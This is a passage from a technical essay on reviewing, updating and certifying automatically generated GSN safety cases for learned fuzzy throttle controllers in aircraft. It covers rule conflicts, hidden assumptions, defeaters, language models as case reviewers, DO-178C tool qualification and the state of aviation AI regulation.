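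*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) formalises the notation itself by translating the GSN standard into an ontology, a machine-readable definition of kinds of things and the relations between them, with 58 additional rules. An engineer can then query a safety case like a database, for example to list the lowest goals that have no solution, or the solutions that do not refer to any document. The second query would quickly find solutions in Timperley's cases that only name a study somebody still has to carry out. If an engineer marks an assumption as invalid, the rules also mark the claims that depend on it as invalid. Marking an assumption as valid does not validate those claims, because one valid assumption does not make a claim true.

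This ontology defines "goal" and "solution" but not "thrust" or "stall", so engineers can use it to find a missing document but not a missing hazard, unless somebody connects it to a vocabulary for aircraft. To decide what the ontology had to cover, Momcilovic and colleagues wrote 15 questions that assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors might want to ask. They imagined these users themselves, so the questions aren't evidence of what real auditors need, but writing such questions first is a useful way to plan any vocabulary.

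### A procedure for choosing and testing a vocabulary

1. List the hazards of the aircraft or other system, and write the safety claim for each in ordinary language before looking at the controller's inputs.
2. Identify the physical quantities in each claim, with an equation if there is one. Give every quantity a single name, a unit and a source, and include a word for readings that are missing or impossible.
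3. Choose a goal that the program can prove only by using those quantities, and write down when the goal should not apply.
4. Put boundaries where the right action or the safety argument changes. Fix the ranges and record them in the safety case as numbers.
5. Write questions that the representation must be able to answer, such as "Which rules can shut off the power below 500 feet?" If the vocabulary cannot express a question, add the missing word or rule.
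6. Describe a known accident in the vocabulary. For Schiphol, check that the argument has a node for the altimeter's accuracy and another for the loss of airspeed.
7. Stretch one range and generate the rules and safety cases again. If a claim reads the same but now applies to a different physical state, put the numbers into the claim.
8. Give two versions of the vocabulary to engineers who wrote neither. Have them predict the controller's action in new states and point out the dangerous ones, and prefer the version with which they make fewer mistakes, even if its tree is larger.

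## Reviewing a generated safety case

Timperley expects people to find and correct faulty assumptions and rules by examining the explanation structures, because the structures are readable. Readers can test this because his thesis prints the throttle strategy and every throttle rule listed for the two aircraft.

The GSN standard recommends four review steps, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise: understand the argument, check its syntax, check that its wording is complete and unambiguous, and then try to defeat it. Each step is harder than the one before. Reviewers who must first dig the argument out of hundreds of pages may get no further than comments on presentation. In a generated case a program can do most of the syntax check, which leaves more time for the last step. This order suits a generated case:

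1. **Assumptions.** List what the argument takes for granted, including what no node mentions.
2. **Rules.** Compare what each rule permits with what its author meant.
3. **Links.** Ask whether each piece of evidence could have counted against its claim.
4. **Determinism.** Look for input states with more than one action.
5. **Coverage.** Count the states that have a rule, and find out what happens in the others.
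6. **Missing hazards.** Compare the case with a hazard list written by people who have not read it.

Assumptions and rules come first because one mistake there can affect every safety case that the program derives.

### Assumptions that no node mentions

A written assumption is fairly easy to review. Someone has to support it with evidence from the real setting and, if the controller could make it false, show that the controller never does. Assumptions that come from negation as failure are harder to find. Suppose an engineer adds this rule to the domain theory:

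`reporting(altimeter,H)` ∧ `!faulty(altimeter)` → `usable(altimeter)`

The program accepts `!faulty(altimeter)` whenever it cannot prove a fault. This happens if the altimeter works, if nobody has tested it, or if it has a fault that no rule describes, and the finished tree looks the same in all three cases. At Schiphol the system classed −8 feet as a valid height, so a fault rule based on that classification would not have detected the fault.

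The safety case therefore treats the lack of a known altimeter fault as grounds for concluding that there is none. This assumes that if the altimeter were faulty, the fault could be derived from the domain theory. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption. Reviewers can easily overlook it in Timperley's diagrams because, for brevity, they omit the failed search below a negated node.

Of the 41 A320 rules, 34 need at least one negation, to compare words that are not next to each other, while none of the 32 glider rules needs any. The negations are harmless as long as the list of words stays the same. But if someone added "maximum" for a new throttle and forgot to state that it means the same as "full", the program would treat the two as different.

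A reviewer should therefore search the domain theory for every exclamation mark and write out the hidden premise as a sentence. Where the list of possibilities is complete by definition, a short justification is enough. Otherwise, it is better to replace the negation with a condition the program has to prove, such as `agree(left_altimeter,right_altimeter)`. This condition would have failed at Schiphol, where only the right-hand altimeter was working. Two altimeters can be wrong together, but the tree would at least contain a claim that a reviewer can dispute. If no such condition is available, the premise belongs in the safety case as an undeveloped goal.

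### Rules that permit more than their author meant

A rule's readable name can mislead a reviewer. Timperley's description of `one_smaller` and the rule's safety claim both refer to the next word down, but the rule accepts any smaller word. If the throttle is at "full", the rule accepts all six other words, including "none".

A reviewer can catch a misleading name by hiding it, describing the rule from its conditions alone and comparing the description with the claim. Another check is to have the program list every answer instead of stopping at the first. There is one possible output when the throttle is at "tiny", two at "small" and so on up to six at "full", for a total of 21. At each throttle setting, the strategy allows a reduction for 28 combinations of climb and height to go, so the domain theory permits 21 × 28 = 588 different rules for 168 input states. If `one_smaller` meant what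 its name suggests, there would be exactly one rule for each state, so an engineer could discover the mismatch before the first flight by counting the rules.

The repair is small. Six facts, from `next_down(full,huge)` to `next_down(tiny,none)`, define the neighbouring words, and the rule uses them in place of `smaller`:

`reporting(I,X)` ∧ `next_down(X,Y)` → `one_smaller(I,Y)`

### Links between claims and evidence

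For each solution in the case, a reviewer can imagine the most unwelcome result the evidence could contain. If the claim would survive that result, the evidence does not support it. Two solutions from Timperley's cases show the difference:

| Claim | Evidence named | Unwelcome result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to climb is always maintained | Study of switch settings over the flight envelope | At some settings, the aircraft cannot climb | The claim fails |
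| The system should not change fuzzy set widths after deployment | Choice of fuzzy sets by simulation | The simulation leads to different sets | None, since the claim is about what happens later |

The first link is worth developing, while the second needs different evidence.

According to Yu and colleagues, the GSN standard lists six attributes for judging whether the premises are sufficient: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. Dependency deserves particular attention in a generated case. If an engineer ran all the studies named in Timperley's cases in the same simulator, an error in its engine model could affect all of them, even though the diagram would show them as separate circles.

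### One input state, several commands

The rule about `one_smaller` has consequences in the list of A320 rules. Timperley's account of the A320 flights does not mention them, and the analysis here comes from comparing his printed rules row by row. The 41 rules cover 37 different input states, because the full-throttle state described earlier and two others have more than one output:

| Throttle | Climb | Height to go | Outputs, with the flight that produced each |
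|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | none | huge (23), large (35), medium (41) |
| large | full | none | medium (29), small (43) |
| small | full | medium | tiny (28), none (35) |

In each state, the first rule to appear lowers the throttle by one word and the later ones lower it further. These four later rules are the only ones in the list that skip a word, and without them every state would have a single output. The 32 glider rules have no conflicts or skipped words, so a reviewer who checked only the glider would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer cannot tell from the printed rules why the program usually selects the neighbouring word but sometimes does not.

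In one common design, a fuzzy controller blends conflicting outputs by taking a weighted average. Suppose the throttle runs from 0 to 1, so that the seven words are centred at 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. If every reading is exactly at the centre of its word, the conflicting rules have equal weight:

| Throttle now | One-word reduction | Average of all the rules for that state |
|---|---|---|
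| 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The blended command is repeatable only once the rule base is fixed. In the first row, the command for the same state would have fallen from 0.83 after flight 23 to 0.75 after flight 35 and 0.67 after flight 41. In the last row, the aircraft gets half the thrust it would have after a one-word reduction.

The reviewer also has to follow the rules in sequence. When the climb is "full" and there is no height to go, the rules lower every throttle setting above "none" by one word. If those two readings stayed the same and the autopilot did not intervene, six successive commands would take the throttle from "full" to "none". At ten commands a second, that could take as little as 0.6 seconds. "The next set down is an appropriate output" could be true of each command even if the sequence were dangerous. The safety case would therefore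 need a claim about how fast the throttle may fall, a need that is not apparent from the rules read individually.

A short program can sort the rules by input state and report duplicates. It can also follow sequences of rules and report any that shut off the power.

### Coverage, and what happens without a rule

The 343 combinations of readings divide as follows:

| Input states | Number | A320 states with a rule |
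|---|---|---|
| Throttle already at "none" | 49 | 0 |
| Aircraft climbing less than the height to go calls for | 126 | 0 |
| Reduction possible, climb "full" | 42 | 31 |
| Reduction possible, climb below "full", throttle "full" | 21 | 6 |
| Reduction possible, climb and throttle both below "full" | 105 | 0 |
| Total | 343 | 37 |

The A320 rules therefore cover 37 of the 168 states in which the domain theory allows a reduction, or 22%. They cover about 11% of all 343 states, but that figure is misleading because nobody would want a reduction rule in the first two groups.

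The first six rules, from flights 4 to 7, all have matching words for the climb and the height to go. The other 35 all have a "full" climb, and none appeared before flight 23, which had the anomalous route and fuel use. Timperley explains the airliner's larger rule base by its spare thrust, but the aircraft had the same spare thrust in the first 22 flights. The change of route may be responsible, or the range of the climb scale may have shrunk so that more readings counted as "full". The reviewer should ask for the ranges used in each flight.

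Each of the glider's 32 rules uses the same word for the climb and the height to go. A glider that is still climbing as it reaches its target height should sometimes produce different words. There may be an innocent explanation, but it would be sensible to check how the program recorded the two readings.

A state without a rule may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the controller does there. In one glider flight with an incomplete rule base, Timperley saw the throttle stay at full for more than a minute while no fuzzy rule was active. That wastes energy and could make a different aircraft overspeed. A safety case should state what happens when no rule applies, such as leaving the throttle to the autopilot, and include evidence for it.

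Counting by words is also only an approximation, because a reading between two centres belongs partly to both words. Suppose the throttle is at "full", the height to go is "large", and the climb belongs to "medium" to degree 0.6 and to "large" to degree 0.4. The program would classify the climb as "medium", which is too slow, and derive no reduction in throttle. But the fuzzy controller already has a rule for a "large" climb and a "large" height to go, which is active to degree 0.4. Because no other rule is active, the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.83 / 0.4 = 0.83, and the controller lowers the throttle even though the aircraft is climbing too slowly.

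So proving that no rule exists for slow climbs would not show that the controller never reduces thrust during one. The coverage check has to test the controller that will fly, including at numerical readings between the centres.

### Hazards that the case leaves out

All the checks so far start from the generated case or its rules, so they can miss a hazard that no part of the domain theory mentions. To find such hazards, people who know the aircraft should write their own hazard list before they see the case. The reviewer then looks for a claim that addresses each hazard and records a gap if there is none. In Timperley's throttle cases, loss of airspeed would be one of the first gaps.

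*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim in a safety case may fail, from the events that a fault tree traces. Some authors also use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions. Patrick Graydon has criticised this wider use, and his criticism suggests that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

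Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) shows how badly the review of a safety case can go wrong. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. The case also left many hazards open or unclassified. In GSN these would have been undeveloped goals, and marking such gaps is of little use unless someone is obliged to act on them.

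Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) based *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* partly on fallacies they found in real safety arguments. The taxonomy includes circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. A program can detect a cycle in a diagram of the argument, but finding omitted evidence requires a reviewer who knows what evidence should be there.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the task of showing that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people given this task tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, which is known as confirmation bias. In hazard analysis, analysts instead start by asking how the system could cause harm.

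Her objection applies strongly to generated cases, because a program repeats any bias in what its authors wrote. Timperley's safety domain theory attaches "Reduction of throttle does not lead to unsafe performance" to every reduction, and contains no entry for the opposite claim. If the authors thought mainly of reasons why the controller is safe, the program will reproduce those reasons for every rule.

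The usual reply is that reviewers should search for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Both are possible for the claim that the throttle moves to the next set down:

- **Rebutting:** The rule from flight 41 moves it from "full" to "medium".
- **Undercutting:** The study that supports the claim tested only rules that move the throttle by one word.

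They list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt and suggest developing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. This partly answers Leveson, because it gives someone the job of showing that the system is unsafe. A counter-case works much less well if the author of the safety case also chooses the objections, since they could choose only those that are easy to answer. It should therefore come from someone with no stake in approval.

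A generator could help with this by including objections as well as supporting claims. GSN has an extension for claims that challenge other parts of an argument, so the objections could be written into the safety domain theory. An entry for `one_smaller` might read "Show that the new setting is only one word lower". A reviewer reading the case for the rule from flight 41 would see at once that this is false. Such entries are worth writing whenever a review finds a mistake, because the program will then include the same objection in the case for every later rule.

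Reviewers also need to record what they find. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, which they arranged under six questions. They warn that poor records make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. A card for the first conflict in the A320 rules might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Three rules give different outputs for one input state. Sorting the rules by input exposed the conflict. |
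| When? | Since flight 35, when the second rule appeared |
| Who? | The reviewer's name and experience with fuzzy controllers |
| Where? | A320 with "full" throttle, "full" climb and no height to go |
| Why does it matter? | The case argues for a reduction of one word, but the controller may make a larger one. |
| How to resolve it? | Redefine `one_smaller`, generate the rules again and repeat the check. Repeated one-word reductions can still cut the power quickly. Reopen if the list of words changes. |

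The last entry is probably the most valuable because it records the remaining risk and keeps the project from treating the repair as complete. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated their cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users, so the cards' effect on real reviews is unknown.

### How far expert reviewers agree

Experts can disagree considerably about whether an objection is good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed the scores that two safety experts gave to 171 defeaters, or objections, written by a language model. The defeaters concerned two large assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

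The experts scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where it is and why it matters. They gave 0 for a missing or unacceptable part, 1 for a generic one and 2 for one that was specific and reasonable. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

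| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative value makes the experts' disagreement look worse than it was. They gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. Each expert gave only one 0, so they disagreed mainly about whether a reason was generic or specific. Even so, a project that lets one expert decide which objections to pursue might drop some that another expert would take seriously.

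Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to score defeaters automatically, using defeaters on which the experts agreed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. They call this scoring objective, which seems too strong because the classifiers learn from the same two experts' judgements. The defeaters on which the experts agreed are also likely to be easier to score. Automatic scores could help reviewers decide which defeaters to read first, but a low score is a poor reason to discard one.

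### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review four assurance cases written by people. Two cases were about cars, one was about a pump that gives patients pain relief, and one was about the security of a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against each of the four steps of the GSN standard. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews (4 models × 4 cases × 4 steps × 3 prompts × 5 runs).

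One of the researchers then scored every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages for the prompt with detailed steps and a worked example:

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.49 |
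| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.53 |

With a plain prompt, overall scores ranged from 2.92 to 3.59. Better instructions helped all four models considerably, but their reviews remained much more informative than useful. A reviewer could easily mistake a detailed, well-organised answer for a careful check.

The models also rated the quality of the assurance cases. Their average ratings were similar, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance, with kappa values between −0.16 and 0.15. A project should not use such a rating as a pass mark.

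Some individual comments were good. DeepSeek-R1 flagged a set of operational test logs that supported two goals in the argument for a self-driving car, one about design and one about operation, because the logs might not cover both. A tired human reviewer might miss this kind of doubtful link.

The models' mistakes were often basic. All four missed some undeveloped goals and some duplicate labels, and sometimes referred to nodes that did not exist. For example, the pump's safety case has two goals labelled G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the second has support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. The models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given them.

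An ordinary program can find duplicate labels and unsupported goals without error, so a project should run one first rather than use a language model for these checks. It should then give the model the documents that the case cites. The model can propose defeaters for particular links in the argument, and an engineer can decide which ones to pursue.

These four models are well behind current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a language model could do today. The study also had no list of the real faults in each case, so it cannot show what share of them the models found.

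A more useful test would be to plant known faults in a generated case. Several could be based on Timperley's rules: an output that skips a word, a negation that hides an untested assumption, evidence that could never count against its claim, and a missing hazard. The project could then count how many faults each reviewer finds and how many false alarms each raises, and give the same case to human engineers for comparison.

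## Updating the case after a change and getting it accepted

When an engineer repairs a faulty rule, or an operator fits a different battery and the program derives new rules for it, the project has a new controller that nobody has approved yet. Whether generating the safety case is worthwhile depends largely on how much of the old approval the project can keep.

### Paying for the change instead of the system

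*Facilitating Reuse of Safety Case Artefacts Using Safety Contracts* (Šljivo, 2015) cites estimates that certification costs 25–75% as much as development, and that verification evidence for highly critical software can cost up to $1,000 per line of code. At that rate, verifying a 10,000-line controller would cost $10 million. If an engineer then changed 50 lines, verifying the whole controller again would cost another $10 million, while verifying only the changed lines would cost $50,000. The right amount of re-verification is somewhere in between, because unchanged lines can depend on changed ones.

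Timperley notes that the cost of recertifying anything beyond a trivial change depends on the size and complexity of the whole system, and argues that it should depend on the size and complexity of the change. This matters a great deal for an unmanned aircraft with exchangeable parts, because each combination of parts needs its own approval. Three power sources, four payloads and two motors make 24 combinations.

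Generating the case makes it easier to compare versions after a change, because a program can produce both in the same way. When people rewrite a case by hand, they also change wording and layout, which makes the important differences harder to find.

### Regenerating and comparing

Timperley suggests generating a case before and after a change and comparing the two to see which claims and evidence are affected. He does not work this out in detail, but a project could do it like this:

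1. Store the approved version: the controller, its safety case, both domain theories, the number ranges, the recorded readings and the version of every tool.
2. Make one change, then generate the rules and cases again from the same recorded readings.
3. Compare the rules, the cases, and the commands that the old and new controllers give for the same numerical readings.
4. Follow each difference up to the claims that depend on it, and list the evidence for those claims.
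5. Renew that evidence, or write down why the old evidence still applies.
6. Have people inspect and approve the result.
7. Release the controller with learning switched off, and store it as the new approved version.

The second step uses recorded readings because a changed controller flies the aircraft differently, so new flights would reach different states and produce different rules, obscuring the effect of the change. The new flights come in the fifth step.

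The fourth step is easier if the argument is linked to a model of the system. Retouniotis links the two so that engineers can maintain the argument semi-automatically when the architecture changes.

The repair to `one_smaller`, which stops rules from skipping a word, is a useful test. If an engineer applied it to the A320's 41 rules and used the same readings, the comparison should look like this:

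| Compared | Differences |
|---|---|
| Control rules | Four disappear and 37 stay the same |
| Explanations of the 37 remaining rules | All change, because a `next_down` fact replaces two nodes in each tree |
| Safety claims attached to those explanations | None |
| Commands when every reading is at the centre of its word | Three input states, if the old controller averaged conflicting rules |

A reviewer who looked only at the explanations would have to read 37 changes, although none of the 37 rules they describe has changed. Comparing the commands identifies the three states that matter. If the old controller averaged conflicting rules, the new one commands more throttle in those states, so the old measurements of fuel use may no longer apply. The comparison should also include readings between the centres, because each deleted rule also influenced the commands for neighbouring readings.

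Timperley says learning has to be off in flight because the system cannot be recertified there and no automatic check is trustworthy enough to approve changes as they occur. The project also has to freeze the number ranges that define the words used in the rules. He suggests that learning might continue outside the certified flight envelope, for example after a failure. The aircraft might well need new behaviour then, but it would be using unapproved rules in a situation for which there is little evidence. A safety case that allowed this would need a separate argument about when learning may restart and what it may change.

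### Comparing the three published cases

Timperley does not label his three published cases by aircraft, but the rule from flight 1 is in the glider's list, and the rules from flights 6 and 23 are in the A320's. The three cases therefore make it possible to test the comparison on a very large hardware change, from an electric glider to an airliner:

| | Glider, flight 1, and A320, flight 6 | A320, flight 6, and A320, flight 23 |
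|---|---|---|
| Throttle command | "Tiny" to "none" in one, "full" to "huge" in the other | "Full" to "huge" in both |
| Shape of the explanation | The same | One branch differs |
| Nodes that differ | All 11 | 3 of the 11 in the flight 6 explanation |
| Attached safety texts | The same | The same |

A program that compared only the shapes would find a difference between two rules for the same airliner, but none between the glider and the airliner. A program that compared every word would report that the whole explanation had changed between the two aircraft. One that compared the safety texts would find no differences.

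None of these results measures risk well. The most important difference is that the glider rule shuts off the power while the A320 rules leave most of it on, but this changes only one word in the goal, from "huge" to "none". Conversely, regenerated code with new line numbers can change many nodes of a safety case without making the aircraft any more dangerous.

A case can even stay the same when the controller's behaviour changes. If the A320's controller averages conflicting rules, the rules added in flights 35 and 41 lower its command in the state that the flight 23 rule covers. Those rules don't change how the flight 23 rule was derived, so a regenerated case for it would match the published one word for word.

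Each safety case covers one rule, but the aircraft responds to all the active rules together. This is a serious problem for Timperley's argument that certification holds as long as the individual safety cases remain valid and the rest of the argument holds. The project therefore also needs a claim about the combined command in each state, and has to check that claim whenever it adds or removes a rule.

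It also makes sense to decide in advance which changes always require a full review, however small they look. For a throttle controller, these should include any new rule that shuts off the power, a second rule for a state that already has one, a changed number range, and a different source for a reading.

### Gain scheduling as the conservative alternative

A project can avoid much of this by computing all the controller's settings before approval. In the simplest controllers, the main setting is the gain, the number by which the controller multiplies an error to get a command:

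elevator angle = K × pitch error

The force on an elevator grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so the gain K at 200 knots should be about a quarter of the gain at 100 knots. A gain-scheduled controller has a table of such gains. The onboard software interpolates between the nearest entries but never changes the table.

Suppose the gain K is 1.00 at 100 knots and 0.25 at 200 knots. At 150 knots, linear interpolation gives 0.625, whereas the square law gives (100/150)² ≈ 0.44. The interpolated gain is about 40% too high, so approving the two entries does not cover the speeds between them. The engineers need more entries and tests at speeds between them. They also need tests in which the speed changes quickly, because a controller that is stable at every fixed speed can become unstable while its gain is changing.

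Timperley describes gain scheduling as trading some adaptability for determinism, and says engineers have used it to certify controllers that would otherwise adapt in flight. A frozen fuzzy rule base is similar but usually less complete, because engineers calculate a gain table for the whole flight regime, whereas his rule base contains only rules for states the aircraft met in training.

The size of the table is a drawback. A table covering ten airspeeds, ten altitudes and five weights needs 500 gains, and covering 24 versions of the aircraft would take 12,000. A program can calculate them easily, but somebody has to provide evidence that they are safe. The table also has no entries for damage that nobody anticipated. Still, if a project can list its operating conditions and hardware in advance, gain scheduling is probably the better choice, because the approved behaviour is much easier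 to define.

### Confining a change with safety contracts

A safety contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour that holds if the assumption is true. Šljivo distinguishes strong contracts, which must hold wherever engineers use the component, from weak contracts, which describe its behaviour only in certain settings.

He cites the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as a warning about careless reuse. Software that had worked well on Ariane 4 failed on the new rocket, whose different trajectory produced a velocity-related value too large to store as a 16-bit number. A strong contract with an upper limit on that value would have given the Ariane 5 engineers a specific assumption to check.

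For a throttle controller and its power source, the contracts might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Contract | Assumption about the power source | Guarantee of the throttle controller |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | It accepts commands from 0 to 1 | Every command is between 0 and 1 |
| Weak | It reaches full power within 2 seconds of a command | Full power is available within 3 seconds of a low-speed warning |

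If engineers replace the battery with a fuel cell that reaches full power in 1.5 seconds, both assumptions still hold and the case for the throttle controller can stay as it is. If the fuel cell takes 4 seconds, the strong contract still holds but the three-second guarantee does not. Every claim that relies on that guarantee then needs new evidence, while the case for the altimeter is unaffected.

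More generally, a new component can replace an old one without reopening its neighbours' cases if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. The aircraft with 24 combinations would then need nine component cases, one for each power source, payload and motor. A program could check whether the contracts match in every combination.

However, contracts limit only the effects that somebody has written into them. A heavier fuel cell raises the stall speed, and a hotter one might disturb a nearby sensor, even if its power output meets the contract. Šljivo acknowledges that reuse is difficult because safety is a property of the whole system. He derives the contracts from failure analyses, so they at least start from ways the components can go wrong, and he generates parts of the safety case from the contracts. Each combination still needs a hazard check of the whole aircraft,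 including its weight and balance.

### Which tools a project has to qualify

Regenerating a case saves little if the project has to re-examine every tool each time, so it should decide early which parts it will trust and which results it will check:

| Part | What a mistake can do | What reduces the need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or code generator | Put an unsafe command into the aircraft | Verifying every generated controller |
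| Prover or model checker | Leave an error in the controller undetected | A separate proof checker or additional tests |
| Domain theory | Make a rule and its justification wrong in the same way | Review by experts who did not write it |
| Argument generator | Leave out a claim or attach the wrong one | Comparison with an independent hazard list |

For civil aircraft, the main guideline on software is DO-178C, and its companion document DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool. A project has to qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate an activity that DO-178C requires, and does not verify the tool's output. DO-178C has three criteria for this:

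- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the project also uses its results to justify leaving out other verification or development work.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the project does not use its results to leave out other work.

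The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Software level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
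| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A rule generator whose output nobody verifies falls under criterion 1. For a few dozen readable rules, verifying the output is probably much less work than qualifying the generator to TQL-1. A prover usually falls under criterion 3, or under criterion 2 if the project drops other checks because of the proof.

The argument generator does not fit any of the criteria well, because it neither produces nor verifies airborne software. But if engineers stop reading the cases because the generator wrote them, they are relying on it for a review that nobody has shown it can do.

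The domain theory is closest to a set of requirements, not a tool, so people have to review it. Timperley expects a saving because a project would certify the learning algorithm once and then only a new domain theory for each application. This is reasonable if the algorithm and the way engineers use it stay the same. If either changed, the project would have to reconsider whether the certification still holds.

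DO-178C may also help to limit the work that new rules create, because it allows engineers to verify certain data files separately from the program that reads them. A gain table or a batch of fuzzy rules could be such a file. Engineers would have to show that the program handles every permitted file correctly, and that they can verify all the behaviour a file's contents produce. Overlapping fuzzy rules make the second condition hard to meet, for the same reason that separate cases for each rule are not enough.

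### Prescribed objectives or a safety argument

DO-178C lists more objectives for software whose failure would be more severe. Timperley's table, which uses the counts from the earlier revision B, has 66 objectives for level A, 28 for level D and none for software whose failure has no effect on safety. An applicant may propose another way to show that the software is acceptable, but the guideline does not define one. Most applicants follow the objectives because this is easier than persuading the authorities to accept an alternative.

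Under the goal-based UK Defence Standard 00-56, the contractor has to present a convincing safety case but has more freedom to choose the methods behind it. Timperley, writing about Issue 3, says this allows a rigorous argument for a novel system instead of reliance on approved processes alone. The Ministry of Defence has since revised the standard, so a project should work from the issue named in its contract.

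A generated GSN case fits the goal-based route better, because the contractor has to deliver a safety case. Under DO-178C, the same case would be supporting material, and the project would still have to meet the standard's objectives. But the freedom of the goal-based route also creates more work, because the contractor has to justify the method of generation and the reviewer has to judge that justification without an agreed list of objectives.

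Timperley also suggests combining the two, using the established objectives for the fixed parts of the system and safety cases for the rules that change. This seems the most practical option for a civil aircraft, although a regulator would have to agree to the division beforehand.

### Aviation rules for learned components in late 2026

The rules for learned components are still incomplete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal contains general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September.

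A second proposal will apply these general standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026, and in September AVweb still described it as a future step. A manufacturer therefore does not yet have a complete set of European requirements for a learned throttle controller.

EASA has gone further in its technical guidance. The draft of its latest AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, adds topics including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). Explanation-based learning is a symbolic method, so the wider scope is relevant to Timperley's approach as well as to trained networks. The draft also explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. This could include a controller that sets the throttle without a pilot's involvement. However, a concept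 paper does not have the force of a regulation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that has finished learning before use from AI that continues to learn in operation. A controller released with learning switched off belongs in the first group, which is much closer to what existing approval methods can handle. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military and Aerospace Electronics, describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. It also says developers must trace every software function to a documented requirement, which is difficult for a trained network but fairly natural for a rule with a derivation.

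The industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. EUROCAE released the draft for comments in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). It had planned to publish the standard by the end of that year, but SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. Before building a safety case around the standard, an applicant should check that a final version exists and that the regulator accepts it.

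Even a final version of ED-324 would not fully cover controllers trained with reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, so a project using such a controller will probably need to agree additional evidence with the regulator.

### Whether a regulator has accepted a generated case

Timperley, Basir et al. and Calinescu et al. present their generated cases as research, and none reports that a regulator accepted one. A regulator may have accepted one without it being publicly known, since many safety cases are confidential and applicants need not announce that a program drafted part of one.

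Regulators are taking an interest in such tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a topic for EASA's work between 2024 and 2027. AVweb reports that in September 2026 EASA chose Xcert AI, a system that helps engineers with certification and compliance, as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at its AI conference. This selection does not mean that EASA has approved the documents Xcert AI produces.

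The first applicant will probably find it easier to get a regulator to accept a safety case that engineers have checked and signed than to accept the program that drafted it. It would help to agree on the argument pattern early and to show the regulator a worked example of one change, with the old and new cases, the differences in behaviour, and the evidence that the engineers renewed.
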